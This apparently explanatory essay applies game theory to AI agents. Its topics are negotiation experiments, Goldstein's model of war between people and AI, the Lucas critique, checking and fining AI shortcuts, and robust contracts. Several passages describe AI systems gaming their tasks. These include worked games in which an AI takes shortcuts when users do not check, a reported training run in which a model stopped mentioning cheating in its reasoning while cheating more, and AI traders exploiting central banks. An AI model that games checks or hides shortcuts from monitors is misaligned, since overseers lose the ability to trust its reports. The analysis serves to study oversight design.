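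Whether people are right to expect cooperation depends on the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which three older models played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 cooperated more than people do and were slow to retaliate against an opponent who occasionally defected. Llama 3 exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated. GPT-4o defected nine times out of ten in the one-off version that He and colleagues used. A person who expected all four models to cooperate would have been right about two, and an ordinary conversation would not have shown her which.

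### When AI agents bargain for people

An AI agent that bargains on someone's behalf can misread its own user as well as the other side. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents with $100 budgets then negotiated without consulting them again. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent judged its user's taste correctly but misjudged what he needed, and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

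In two parallel versions, each employee was equally likely to have Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of these versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku, which could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise that they are losing out. This is plausible, but the preferences are weak evidence for it, because people ended up with different goods in each version, and getting something they really wanted could easily matter more to them than a few dollars per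 deal.

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, presumably expecting better prices. These instructions had no statistically significant effect once the researchers accounted for those employees' higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, also found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did.

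Before trading began, each agent chatted with its user for five minutes and then ranked ten books. Its ranking agreed with the user's own on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where guessing would get 22 or 23 right. The agents then traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about what their users liked, so better negotiators would not have fixed the problem.

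People and AI agents may also reach similar results in different ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a study in which groups of people and groups of language models gained about the same in total from bargaining. The models made cautious offers that were usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. If a model that tends to concede bargains with a person who holds out, the person will probably get more, even though the totals might suggest an even split. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites supporting research in which models conceded where a person would have held out, and persistent opponents could exploit them.

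A forecaster also has to consider whether people will let an agent bargain for them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports on three-person bargaining games in which 243 participants had access to an AI adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on their own ideas, and a delegate that acted for them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* summarises a similar study, in which people preferred the adviser, which left them in control, although they did better with the delegate. Erlei and colleagues found a similar reluctance to delegate, so a capable agent is likely to help people less in practice than tests of its bargaining skill suggest.

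### When the two sides could fight

Bargaining can also fail completely. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers future AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, reason strategically, and are about as powerful as people. He uses political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model of war to answer whether the two sides would fight or make a deal.

Two sides, A and B, want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, a share *d* of the pot is destroyed and the winner takes the rest. If A's chance of winning is *p*, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, so a deal can make both sides better off by sharing what a fight would destroy. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

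There may be no such split if the two sides disagree about who would win. Let *a* be A's estimate of its own chance and *b* be B's estimate of A's chance. A then demands at least *a*(1 − *d*), and B demands at least (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*). No deal can satisfy both if these demands add up to more than 1, which happens when

*a* − *b* > *d*/(1 − *d*)

With *d* = 0.2, the limit is 0.25. Suppose A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 40 per cent. A demands 0.56 and B demands 0.48. These add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to divide, so they fight. If A's true chance is 55 per cent, A gets 0.44 on average and B gets 0.36. Both would have done better with a split of 0.54 to 0.46, but each would have rejected it because it expected to get more by fighting.

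Mistakes about the odds lead to war in this model only if each side rates its own chances higher than the other side does. If both believe that A has a 90 per cent chance of winning when the truth is 50, they can still make a deal, though a bad one for B. If each underrates its own chances, there is even more room for agreement. If both expect a fight to destroy 5 per cent of the pot, a disagreement of just over 5 percentage points about the odds is enough to prevent a deal, but if they expect it to destroy at least half, even total disagreement does not prevent one. The model therefore implies that conflict is most likely when both sides expect it to destroy little.

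Goldstein gives several reasons why the odds of winning a war between people and AI would be unusually hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's benchmark score into a chance of winning. There has never been such a war to learn from, and much of the fighting might be over computer networks instead of territory. Some weapons that work on people, such as biological ones, may not affect an AI. AI systems are also hard to interpret, can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and make decisions much faster than people do.

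Goldstein argues that people and AI may estimate the odds differently even when they have the same evidence, because they may analyse it in very different ways. Uncertainty alone might not stop them from agreeing, since two sides that know nothing might both say 50 per cent and make a deal. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many will regard AI systems as tools that could never be a real opponent. Each side may also gain from exaggerating its strength, and bluffs are more effective when the other side is very uncertain to begin with.

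Differences in analysis alone are a weak reason to expect war, because they could just as easily make the two sides too pessimistic about their own chances. Overconfidence is a stronger reason. If people are certain that they would win and *d* is 0.2, they will demand 0.8 of the pot, and the AI will accept the rest only if it puts its own chance of winning at 25 per cent or less. But people do not always underrate AI, as some of the students in the guessing game overrated the chatbots, although a game for £3 is weak evidence of how a government would assess a military threat.

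Even if both sides agree on the odds, a deal can fail because one of them is becoming stronger. Suppose there is a new pot every year for ten years, and whoever wins a war takes all the remaining pots, each reduced by a fifth. The AI's chance of winning is 30 per cent in the first year and 80 per cent afterwards. If people fight at once, they expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, or 5.6 in total. If they wait, the AI can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year from fighting later, so it has no reason to leave them more than 0.36. Even with the whole of the first pot, people would then get at most 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24, which is less than they expect from fighting at once. Both sides would do better if people got 0.6 of every pot and the AI got 0.4, since the AI expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a year from an immediate war. But people cannot trust the AI to keep to that agreement once it is stronger. Goldstein considers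 this a serious danger because AI capabilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps.

### Predicting a single interaction

Suppose a company wants to predict how well its AI purchasing agent will negotiate with a human supplier. The supplier won't sell below $80, and the company won't pay more than $100.

1. Write down the game as each side sees it, including its aims, its options and what it believes about the other. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) warns against assuming that models respond to the incentives that people do. A human buyer might worry about losing her job over a bad deal, but the agent has no job to lose.
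2. Find out which beliefs could change the outcome. If the agent thinks the supplier's minimum is $85 instead of $80, it may pay a little too much. If it thinks the minimum is $105, it will walk away from a deal that would have benefited both sides, so this is the belief to check first.
3. Predict each side's behaviour from records of how it has behaved with similar opponents, and use the equilibrium as a comparison. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses an equilibrium in this way to distinguish agents that create value from those that give it away to the other side or destroy it through delay.
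4. Run a small trial with the same model, tools and instructions, and vary what the agent knows about the supplier. If its offers change when it learns that the supplier is another AI, the prediction has to include what it will believe about its opponent.
5. Before the negotiation, write down a probability for each outcome and for the steps that lead to it, such as how often the supplier will reject the first offer.

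Recording these probabilities lets the company notice early that a prediction is failing. If it expected suppliers to accept 90 per cent of first offers, four refusals in the first ten would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Six prices in a row above the median forecast would happen about once in 64 times, even if each price looked unremarkable. A good result reached by unexpected steps is also a warning, as with the labels that raised earnings without changing how often people delegated. If either side does something that isn't on the company's list of options, the company has to write the game down again, because adjusting the probabilities won't be enough. It should do the same after an update to the model.

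A prediction that is correct for one negotiation may fail across a thousand, because a supplier who meets the same model repeatedly can learn when it concedes and exploit this every time. Users can also affect one another. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that users face a prisoner's dilemma, in which relying on AI with little checking can suit each user but lower the quality of the information they all depend on.

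## Predicting what a change of rules will do

Records of past behaviour predict the next negotiation well as long as the rules stay the same. A new rule can change how both sides behave, and a forecast that leaves out these changes can be badly wrong even if its data were accurate.

### The Lucas critique

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. As Brunnermeier summarises it, when a policy changes, people adjust their decision rules, so the relationships an analyst estimated under the old policy change too. In the textbook example, unemployment in the 1950s and 1960s tended to be lower in years when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that governments could keep unemployment low by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into their wages and prices, and the gain in employment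 disappears.

The old pattern was real, and it could still have predicted next year's unemployment if governments had changed nothing. But it failed to predict what would happen if they tried to exploit it. Similarly, the user who wrongly thought her AI system liked to be thorough could predict its next report but not how it would respond to a change.

The usual remedy is to work out behaviour from things the policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what they can do. In the accept-or-check game, those things are the payoffs. An analyst who knows them can calculate a new equilibrium for each rule change.

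### Making checks cheaper

Suppose a company gives its staff a tool that makes an AI system's reports easier to check. The effort of checking now takes 0.5 points off the user's payoff instead of 1, while the AI's payoffs stay the same.

| | AI is thorough | AI takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| User checks | 3.5, 2 | 2.5, 0 |

In the company's records, two thirds of reports are thorough. An analyst who assumes this will continue calculates that checking is worth 3.5 × 2/3 + 2.5 × 1/3 = 3.17 on average, while accepting is still worth 2.67. The analyst therefore predicts everyone will check every report and get 3.17 on average.

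But an AI that expects a check every time has no reason to take shortcuts, and if it takes none, users gain by accepting. In the new equilibrium, accepting gives the user 4*p* and checking gives 2.5 + *p*, where *p* is the share of thorough reports. These are equal when *p* is 5/6. The AI's payoffs haven't changed, so *q*, the share of reports that users accept, is still 2/3, and users still check the other third. Their payoff is 4 × 5/6 = 3.33.

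The analyst forecast the payoff fairly closely but got the behaviour wrong. About a quarter of the users' gain comes from easier checks and the rest from better reports. If the company judged the tool by whether staff checked more often, it would conclude that the tool had failed. Checking would probably increase for a while, until the AI became more thorough and users found they could check less again.

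This depends on the AI adapting, which it could do in two ways. It might learn about the checks from its instructions or earlier messages and take them into account, or its developer might train it on records from after the change. There is some evidence for the first. *Why do models task game*, which examines why models score well without doing the task as intended, reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to do this depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. If the AI cannot learn of the change and nobody retrains it, the simple forecast of 3.17 is right.

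The tool also doesn't help a user who is certain that the AI always prefers to be thorough. She sees no benefit in checking, so she wouldn't do it even if it lowered her payoff by only 0.01. If the AI knows this, it takes a shortcut every time, and she gets 0 with or without the tool. Telling her how often reports contain shortcuts would help her much more than making checks easier. Even one check made out of curiosity could be enough, because it would show her a shortcut she thought impossible.

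### Fining shortcuts

Now suppose that checking lowers the user's payoff by 1, as before, but the AI loses 1 for every shortcut that a user detects. A detected shortcut then gives the AI −1 instead of 0. For a language model, this penalty might be a deduction from its training score.

If users keep checking a third of reports, a shortcut gets the AI an average of 3 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1.67, less than the 2 it gets from thorough work. An analyst who assumes users won't change their behaviour will therefore predict that shortcuts disappear and that users get 3.67.

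Users would then have little reason to check. A shortcut now gives the AI 3*q* − (1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 1. In equilibrium this equals 2, so *q* is 3/4 and users check only a quarter of reports. The fine doesn't change users' payoffs, so the AI is still thorough two thirds of the time and users still get 2.67. They now unknowingly accept a shortcut on 25 per cent of jobs, up from 22 per cent before the fine.

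A bigger fine doesn't make the AI more thorough, because users respond by checking less. If the fine is *f*, they check a share 1/(3 + *f*) of reports, so with a fine of 7 they check one in ten. In this kind of equilibrium, each side's payoffs determine the other side's behaviour, so the AI's thoroughness depends on how much effort checking takes the user.

The result depends on users being free to check less. If the company required them to check a third of reports, the fine of 1 would make the AI thorough every time. Even if they are free to check less, the first few months will look like a complete success if the AI responds to the fine before users notice any improvement.

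A fine can also discourage people from reporting violations. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) distinguishes a fine's partial effect, which holds the other side's behaviour fixed, from its equilibrium effect, which includes the other side's response. When it is unclear whether someone broke a rule, a higher fine may make others less willing to punish, which weakens the deterrent. A user who is 60 per cent sure that the AI has taken a shortcut might report it if the AI would lose a point, but say nothing if her team would lose the AI for a month.

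### Whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts

The prediction that harsher punishment leads to fewer checks and no less wrongdoing seems hard to believe, so it is worth testing. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) notes that the equilibrium could explain why many field studies failed to find that higher punishment reduces crime. But many things besides punishment affect crime rates, so there could be other explanations.

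*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the prediction in a laboratory in Leipzig, where 196 people played 30 rounds of a game similar to accept-or-check. Half the players could steal from another player, gaining 5 while the victim lost 10. The other half could pay 5 to inspect one potential thief, and earned 10 if they caught a theft. The punishment for a detected theft was 6 in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. The first of two experiments began with the low punishment and the second with the high one.

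In equilibrium, the theft rate is the cost of inspecting divided by the reward for a catch, or 5/10, whatever the punishment. The inspection rate is the thief's gain divided by the punishment, so raising the punishment from 6 to 25 should lower it from 5/6 to 5/25. The table compares these predictions with the range of rates in the middle half of rounds.

| | Equilibrium | First experiment | Second experiment |
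|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The higher punishment reduced theft by about 20 percentage points in both experiments, so the equilibrium forecast was wrong about theft. It correctly predicted that inspection would fall but greatly overestimated the drop.

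A forecast that ignored the inspectors would have been no more accurate. With about half of thefts detected, increasing the punishment from 6 to 25 raises the expected punishment from about 3 to about 13. Since a theft gains 5, the forecast would be that everyone steals under the low punishment and nobody does under the high one. People's behaviour fell between the two forecasts. Many people also failed to maximise their expected gain. Under the high punishment in the first experiment, a theft gained 5 and carried an expected punishment of nearly 9, but about 40 per cent of potential thieves still stole.

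Inspectors in this game learned after each round whether their player had stolen, even if they had not inspected. A user who accepts work in which an AI system took a shortcut usually doesn't find out, so she would probably adapt more slowly than the inspectors did.

Rauhut and Junker also simulated simple learning programs playing the same game. Each program took the action that would be better if the other side kept stealing or inspecting as often as it had in that program's past rounds. Averaged over 1,000 rounds, the rates of theft and inspection matched the equilibrium, but they swung above and below it during the run. In a population like this, an equilibrium forecast can be accurate over a year and badly wrong in most weeks. Adding a little randomness to the programs' choices removed most of the swings.

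With more randomness, punishment began to deter theft, and programs whose decisions were about half random came close to the human results. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because they set the amount of randomness by comparing the simulations with the data, and they acknowledge that the kind of randomness they chose affects the results. Still, the result suggests that fines may deter AI agents less than they deter people, if the agents respond to incentives more consistently than people do and their users also respond quickly.

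### When better alignment makes users worse off

A rule can also change whether people use an AI system. Suppose a regulator requires developers to bring their systems' choices closer to what users want. If users kept delegating exactly the same decisions, the requirement could only help them. But it can change what they delegate, and He and colleagues prove that it can hurt users who see only part of the difference between an AI's choices and their own.

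In the model, the best action depends on details of the problem that the user doesn't know. She has three options. She can learn the details, which takes time and attention equivalent to a loss of *c*, and then choose the best action. She can take a default action without learning them, such as leaving her savings where they are. Or she can delegate to an AI, which knows the details but misses her ideal action by *b*, its bias. Her loss from a wrong action is the square of the error. Suppose that the default loses 1 on average and that *c* is more than 1, so that learning the details is never worthwhile.

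Her loss from delegating is *b*², so she should delegate only if *b* is less than 1. But suppose she expects the AI to choose more like a person than it does, and so estimates the bias at half its true size. She then expects a loss of (*b*/2)² and will delegate whenever *b* is less than 2.

| AI's bias | Loss she expects from delegating | Her choice | Her actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | Default action | 1 |
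| 1.9 | 0.90 | Delegate | 3.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | Delegate | 0.81 |

When the bias falls from 2.1 to 1.9, her loss more than triples, because the improvement leads her to use a system that is still much worse than doing nothing. Further improvement reduces the loss, but she remains worse off than at the start until the bias falls below 1.

Even a small mistake can lead her to choose wrongly. At a bias of 1.9, she would choose correctly if she saw 53 per cent of the bias instead of 50. People in the experiment by He and colleagues did far worse than that. If a user saw only 20 per cent of the bias, equivalent to the best of their nine accuracy scores, she would delegate to any system with a bias below 5.

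The same arithmetic applies to people who project their individual tastes onto the AI. Suppose the AI suits the average person perfectly, and each user assumes it shares half of her difference from the average. A user with slightly more unusual tastes can then lose less, because she avoids a bad decision to delegate. A user who differs from the average by 2.1 expects delegating to be worse than her own default, so she takes the default and loses 1. A user who differs by 1.9 expects delegating to be better, so she delegates and loses 3.61.

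In the model, users never learn from their losses. Someone who lost 3.61 every week would probably notice, at least when the losses are easy to see, as with a bad flight booking, but losses from a badly chosen pension may take decades to appear. A regulator could allow for this by forecasting how much an improvement will better the AI's choices, how many more people will then delegate, and for which decisions.

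### When a penalty changes the evidence

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an earlier training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its answers. The penalty changed what the model wrote about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Google gives this result as a reason for not penalising what its models write when they reason.

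Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions that usually go with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

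Anyone who monitored the model by looking for those terms would have seen a large improvement. But suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent as the features associated with them. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and taken about 46 silently, up from 11. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would therefore have missed four times as many shortcuts as before.

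The model could avoid losing points either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Training could easily have favoured the second, because it kept whatever reward the shortcuts earned. This change in behaviour could therefore happen without the model knowing about the penalty or planning to get around it.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in the comparison run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in this one. The evidence that the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts is weaker, because reward training can teach a model to take more shortcuts even without a penalty. The run was also small and not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. The result still suggests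 a risk in penalising a behaviour and measuring success with the same signal that triggers the penalty.

### Central banks and AI traders

Brunnermeier argues that the Lucas critique "bites twice" for AI agents. They may adapt to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly than people do, so past patterns break down sooner. The usual remedy, which is to start from agents' stable aims, is also unavailable because nobody can read an AI's aims in its parameters. He adds that an AI's behaviour can shift with its instructions, retraining, deployment setting and the oversight it expects.

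Brunnermeier's main case is the central bank. It sets a very short-term interest rate, but most households and firms borrow for longer, at rates that depend on what traders expect the bank to do next. So the bank explains its decision rule to traders, and studies market prices to find out what they know about the economy. In his scenario, AI traders learn the bank's decision rule from decades of speeches, minutes and decisions. But the bank can no longer work out from prices what the traders know, because it doesn't know how they turned their information into bids.

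Traders who can predict what the bank will do can also exploit it. Suppose an investment gains 5 with a probability of 90 per cent and loses 50 with a probability of 10 per cent. It loses 0.5 on average, so a sensible trader avoids it. If traders know that the bank will step in during a crisis and halve their loss, the investment gains 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 on average. Many then buy it, which makes a crisis more likely and gives the bank little choice but to step in. An economist who estimated the risk of a crisis from earlier years, when traders expected no help, would greatly underestimate it.

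Human traders have long taken advantage of central banks in this way. Brunnermeier worries that AI traders could do it through strategies that the bank recognises only afterwards, much as commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. Several AI traders could even coordinate without communicating, leaving no evidence of a plan.

He presents this scenario as unlikely but serious, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. His policy suggestions, which he describes as speculative, include simple, strict rules that rely less on understanding the other side.

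Rajan, who questions whether AI is so different from people, thinks the greatest danger may be that many AI systems act alike. His example is portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares automatically as prices fell, which many investors were using when markets crashed in 1987. That strategy was easy to explain, which suggests that regulators should worry about AI systems acting alike even when they understand how those systems behave.

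Rajan also doubts that AI traders will act alike. He asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three different poems. This is weak evidence of how they would trade, since systems with different prose styles could still all sell at the first sign of trouble. Both economists cite more relevant research, which according to Brunnermeier finds that language models coordinate less than simpler programs that learn to trade by trial and error. Rajan adds that an AI might stay calm and keep buying when people panic, and he concludes that changes in policy need more experience and debate.

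Central bankers were interested but not alarmed. Saphir, who covered the meeting for Reuters, reports that they were paying more attention to the near-term effects of AI and other financial innovations. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said papers presenting such stark alternatives can help the discussion.

Relationships seen in past data can change even if AI systems are easy to understand. Lenzu (2026) argues in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* that AI can alter how shortages and surges in demand affect prices, by changing how firms produce, set prices and form expectations. Inflation could then behave differently even if the usual measures of spare capacity in the economy stayed the same. A central bank would have to update its forecasting models here too, but it could use ordinary methods.

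The first part of Brunnermeier's argument seems stronger than the second. Economists needed a theory of what people want because they could not show the same economy two policies. With access to an AI trading system, an analyst can give one copy the current rule and another the proposed rule, then compare what they do. Brunnermeier accepts such experiments, along with calculating ranges instead of single forecasts and running stress tests across several systems and versions. But an analyst can't learn from these copies what happens after retraining, or when thousands of different systems respond to one another. A central bank would also need traders to hand over their systems, and the traders have good reason to refuse.

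### How to forecast a rule change

If the company with the AI market reports has to choose between the checking tool and the fine, it can begin by listing everyone who could respond. Users can check more or less often, the AI can respond to what it learns while working, and its developer can retrain it. Managers might switch to another model or give the AI work they used to do themselves.

The company should ask how each of them would find out about the change. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach point out that authorities usually announce penalties publicly, while how closely they monitor is much harder to see. The AI's developer would certainly know about a fine built into training, but an AI might never learn that staff had started to check more often unless somebody told it or trained it on the results.

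The company doesn't know what each side believes, so it should calculate the effect under several plausible assumptions. The table shows how much the user's payoff per report would rise under each. In the first three rows, the AI is the opportunistic one from the original game, and both sides start from the old equilibrium. The last row also has the opportunistic AI.

| Assumption | Checking costs half as much | Fine of 1 |
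|---|---|---|
| Only the AI adapts | +0.17 | +1.00 |
| Only users adapt | +0.50 | 0 |
| Both adapt fully | +0.67 | 0 |
| 90 per cent of AI systems are careful, and both sides know it | 0 | 0 |
| Users wrongly trust the AI, and it knows this | 0 | 0 |

The tool helps in three rows, while the fine helps in only one, and the situation in that row is likely to be temporary. At a cost of 0.3 per report, the tool is worth buying only if users adapt and enough systems are opportunistic, so the company should first find out how many reports contain shortcuts.

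The table leaves out the more dangerous case, in which users never check but the AI is thorough because it wrongly expects them to. If the new tool records every check and the AI can read the records, the AI will discover that nobody checks, and the users' payoff will fall from 4 to 0. A company that suspects it is in this position should keep those records from the AI.

A pilot can show which row is closest to the truth, and it gives better evidence than a model's simulation of how staff would respond. The company could give the tool to a random half of its teams and have an independent auditor check a sample of reports from each half, including reports that users accepted without reading. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in thorough work from 2/3 to 5/6, the auditor would need about 100 reports from each half, or more if the same mistake tends to recur in many reports.

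A pilot may be too small for the AI to adapt to it. If the developer trains one model on data from thousands of customers, a trial in a single company will hardly affect it. The pilot would then measure the tool's gain of 0.50, shown in the second row of the table, but miss the further gain from giving the tool to every customer. A small pilot of the fine might show no effect, while introducing it everywhere might produce a gain of 1.00 that disappears as users stop checking. The company should therefore repeat the measurement after the next model update, and again once users have had time to change their habits.

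The company should compare both behaviour and payoffs with the forecast. The predicted gains from the tool are similar in the second and third rows, but in one row users check every report and the AI is no more thorough than before, while in the other users check a third of reports and the work improves. A result that fits none of the rows suggests that somebody has an option that the company left out. If users detect fewer shortcuts after the fine but the auditor finds as many as before, the company should look at how often users still check and whether the AI has begun to take shortcuts that a normal check doesn't reveal.

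## Designing rules that work despite the ignorance

A company may finish piloting an AI system without knowing everything it can do or what it expects of its users. The company then needs a rule that works tolerably well whichever of its assumptions about the system are true. Such rules usually give up some benefit in ordinary cases to limit the damage in bad ones. The company can choose a rule that requires little knowledge of the AI, use an AI that asks when it is unsure, encourage each side to prove what it knows, or extend the AI's permissions in stages.

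### Paying a share of the result

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows only some of the actions an agent can take. She sees only how much he produces and can't assign probabilities to actions she hasn't thought of, so she judges each contract by the worst average result it could lead to.

Suppose she knows of one action, which produces output worth 100 and costs the agent 25 in effort. If she pays him a share *s* of whatever he produces, this action gives him 100*s* − 25. He will choose something else only if it gives him at least as much, so his average pay must be at least 100*s* − 25 whatever he does. For every dollar she pays him, she keeps (1 − *s*)/*s* dollars. Her own average is therefore at least

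(1 − *s*)/*s* × (100*s* − 25) = (1 − *s*)(100 − 25/*s*)

This guarantee is 11.7 for a share of 30 per cent and 13.75 for a share of 80 per cent. It reaches its maximum of 25 when *s* is the square root of 25/100, or 1/2. Carroll proves that no other fixed contract, however complicated, guarantees more. Offering a menu of contracts, as in Stiglitz's screening, doesn't raise the guarantee either.

Other contracts can go wrong. Suppose she instead pays a bonus of 30 if output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise. If the known action is the agent's only option, she keeps 70, compared with 50 under the half share. But suppose he also has an effortless gamble that produces 100 one time in five and nothing otherwise. Under the bonus, he gets an average of 6 from the gamble and 5 from the known action, so he gambles and she gets 14 on average. Under the half share, he gets an average of 10 from the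 gamble and 25 from the known action, so he does the work and she gets 50.

The half share leaves her with less than she could keep if she were certain that the agent had no other options. She could then pay him just enough to cover his effort and keep 75.

She can guarantee more by drawing the agent's share at random and showing it to him before he acts. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) works out the best way to do this. In this example she would draw a share between 0 and about 62 per cent, and her guarantee would rise from 25 to about 38. But about 30 per cent of the draws would give the agent less than a quarter of the output, too little to make the known action worth his effort. If his only alternative is to do nothing, she gets about 38 on average, less than the 50 she would get from the fixed half share. The higher guarantee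 also requires that the agent's options don't depend on the draw. An AI that searched for new options after seeing its share could remove the advantage.

### What a share means for an AI

A language model earns no money, so the nearest equivalent of a share is its score in training. A developer could make the score rise in proportion to the value of the work, instead of awarding points for passing a test. The developer gives up nothing by awarding points, so it has no reason to be sparing with them. If each unit of output earns *k* points, and the known action produces 100 units but has a drawback for the system equivalent to losing 25 points, any action the system prefers must produce at least 100 − 25/*k* units, or 97.5 when *k* = 10.

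This looks much better than a guarantee of 25, but it assumes that the system maximises its score and that the score measures real output, neither of which is certain. A system may learn an aim that only coincided with high scores in training, like the trading system that learned to hold long-term bonds. A share protects the principal against unknown ways of doing the work, but not against unknown ways of changing the measurement. Carroll warns that his model doesn't suit cases where the agent could gain a great deal from a harmful action, such as stealing all the output. An AI that can tamper with its own score is a similar case.

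Brunnermeier gives an example from finance. Value-at-risk, a common measure of risk, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 5 per cent of days. It doesn't show how large those rare losses are. Suppose a strategy gains 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 200 on the remaining day. By this measure it has no risk of loss, yet it loses about 1 a day on average. An AI that maximises returns within a limit on value-at-risk may find such strategies without intending to deceive.

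A customer could instead pay the developer a share of what the system earns or saves. The developer does want money and can change the system's training. This arrangement works only if the customer can tell how much of the result came from the AI, and it gives the developer no reason to prevent harm to people outside the contract.

### Blunt rules, separate markets and random checks

Brunnermeier cites Carroll's result in support of strict, simple rules for finance. A finely tuned rule requires the regulator to understand those it regulates, and a better-informed trader can exploit each extra detail. Suppose a regulator lets banks borrow 20 times their capital to buy assets with a high safety rating and 5 times for everything else. An AI might find assets that have the rating but aren't safe. A flat limit of 10 times would remove the reason to look for them, but it would also halve the amount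 banks can borrow for safe assets. Brunnermeier acknowledges that blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike, and calls this "a retreat".

He also proposes separate markets, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If AI trading breaks down, people can still trade in the slow market, and running it keeps their skills in use. Separation also makes it more realistic to switch AI trading off in an emergency. In a single market, a sudden shutdown could strand traders halfway through hedging their risks and remove most of the buyers and sellers. But in normal times each separate market has fewer participants, which makes trading more expensive and spreads risk less widely.

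Central banks have traditionally been vague about whether they would rescue traders in a crisis. Brunnermeier expects AI to work out any hidden pattern in their decisions, so he thinks banks could stay unpredictable only by choosing truly at random within announced limits. In the earlier example, an investment lost 0.5 on average if the bank never helped and gained 2 if it always halved the traders' losses in a crisis. If the bank helps with probability *r*, the average is −0.5 + 2.5*r*, so traders avoid the investment as long as *r* is below 20 per cent. But the bank must then withhold help in more than four crises in five on average, and its announcement won't deter traders who expect it to give in.

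In the accept-or-check game, random checks need less resolve. When users decide for themselves, they check a third of reports and get 2.67 per report. Suppose the company instead picks 40 per cent of reports at random, requires users to check those, and tells the AI the rate. A shortcut then gives the AI 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 on average, less than the 2 it gets from thorough work, so it is always thorough. Users get 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 per report.

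The company doesn't need to know the AI's payoffs precisely. Checking half the reports would deter even an AI that valued an undetected shortcut at 3.9 instead of 3, and it would lower users' payoff by only another 0.1 per report. But users will find good work every time they check, so checking will seem like a waste of time. If they start skipping checks, the shortcuts will return. No rate of checking will deter an AI that can hide its shortcuts from a check.

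### An AI that is unsure of its aim

An AI system that is unsure what its user wants can have a reason to let that user stop it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which an AI can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a folder. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the deletion is worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Deleting the folder is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks and the user knows what she wants, she will approve the deletion only if it helps her, so asking is worth 6 on average. An agent that wants what she wants will therefore ask, even if no rule requires it to.

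This reason weakens if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, so it is better than deleting only if *e* is below 40 per cent. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that she wants the deletion, deleting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it should ask only if she is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. If each request then also takes time worth 0.5 to her, the agent gains nothing by asking, even if she never makes mistakes.

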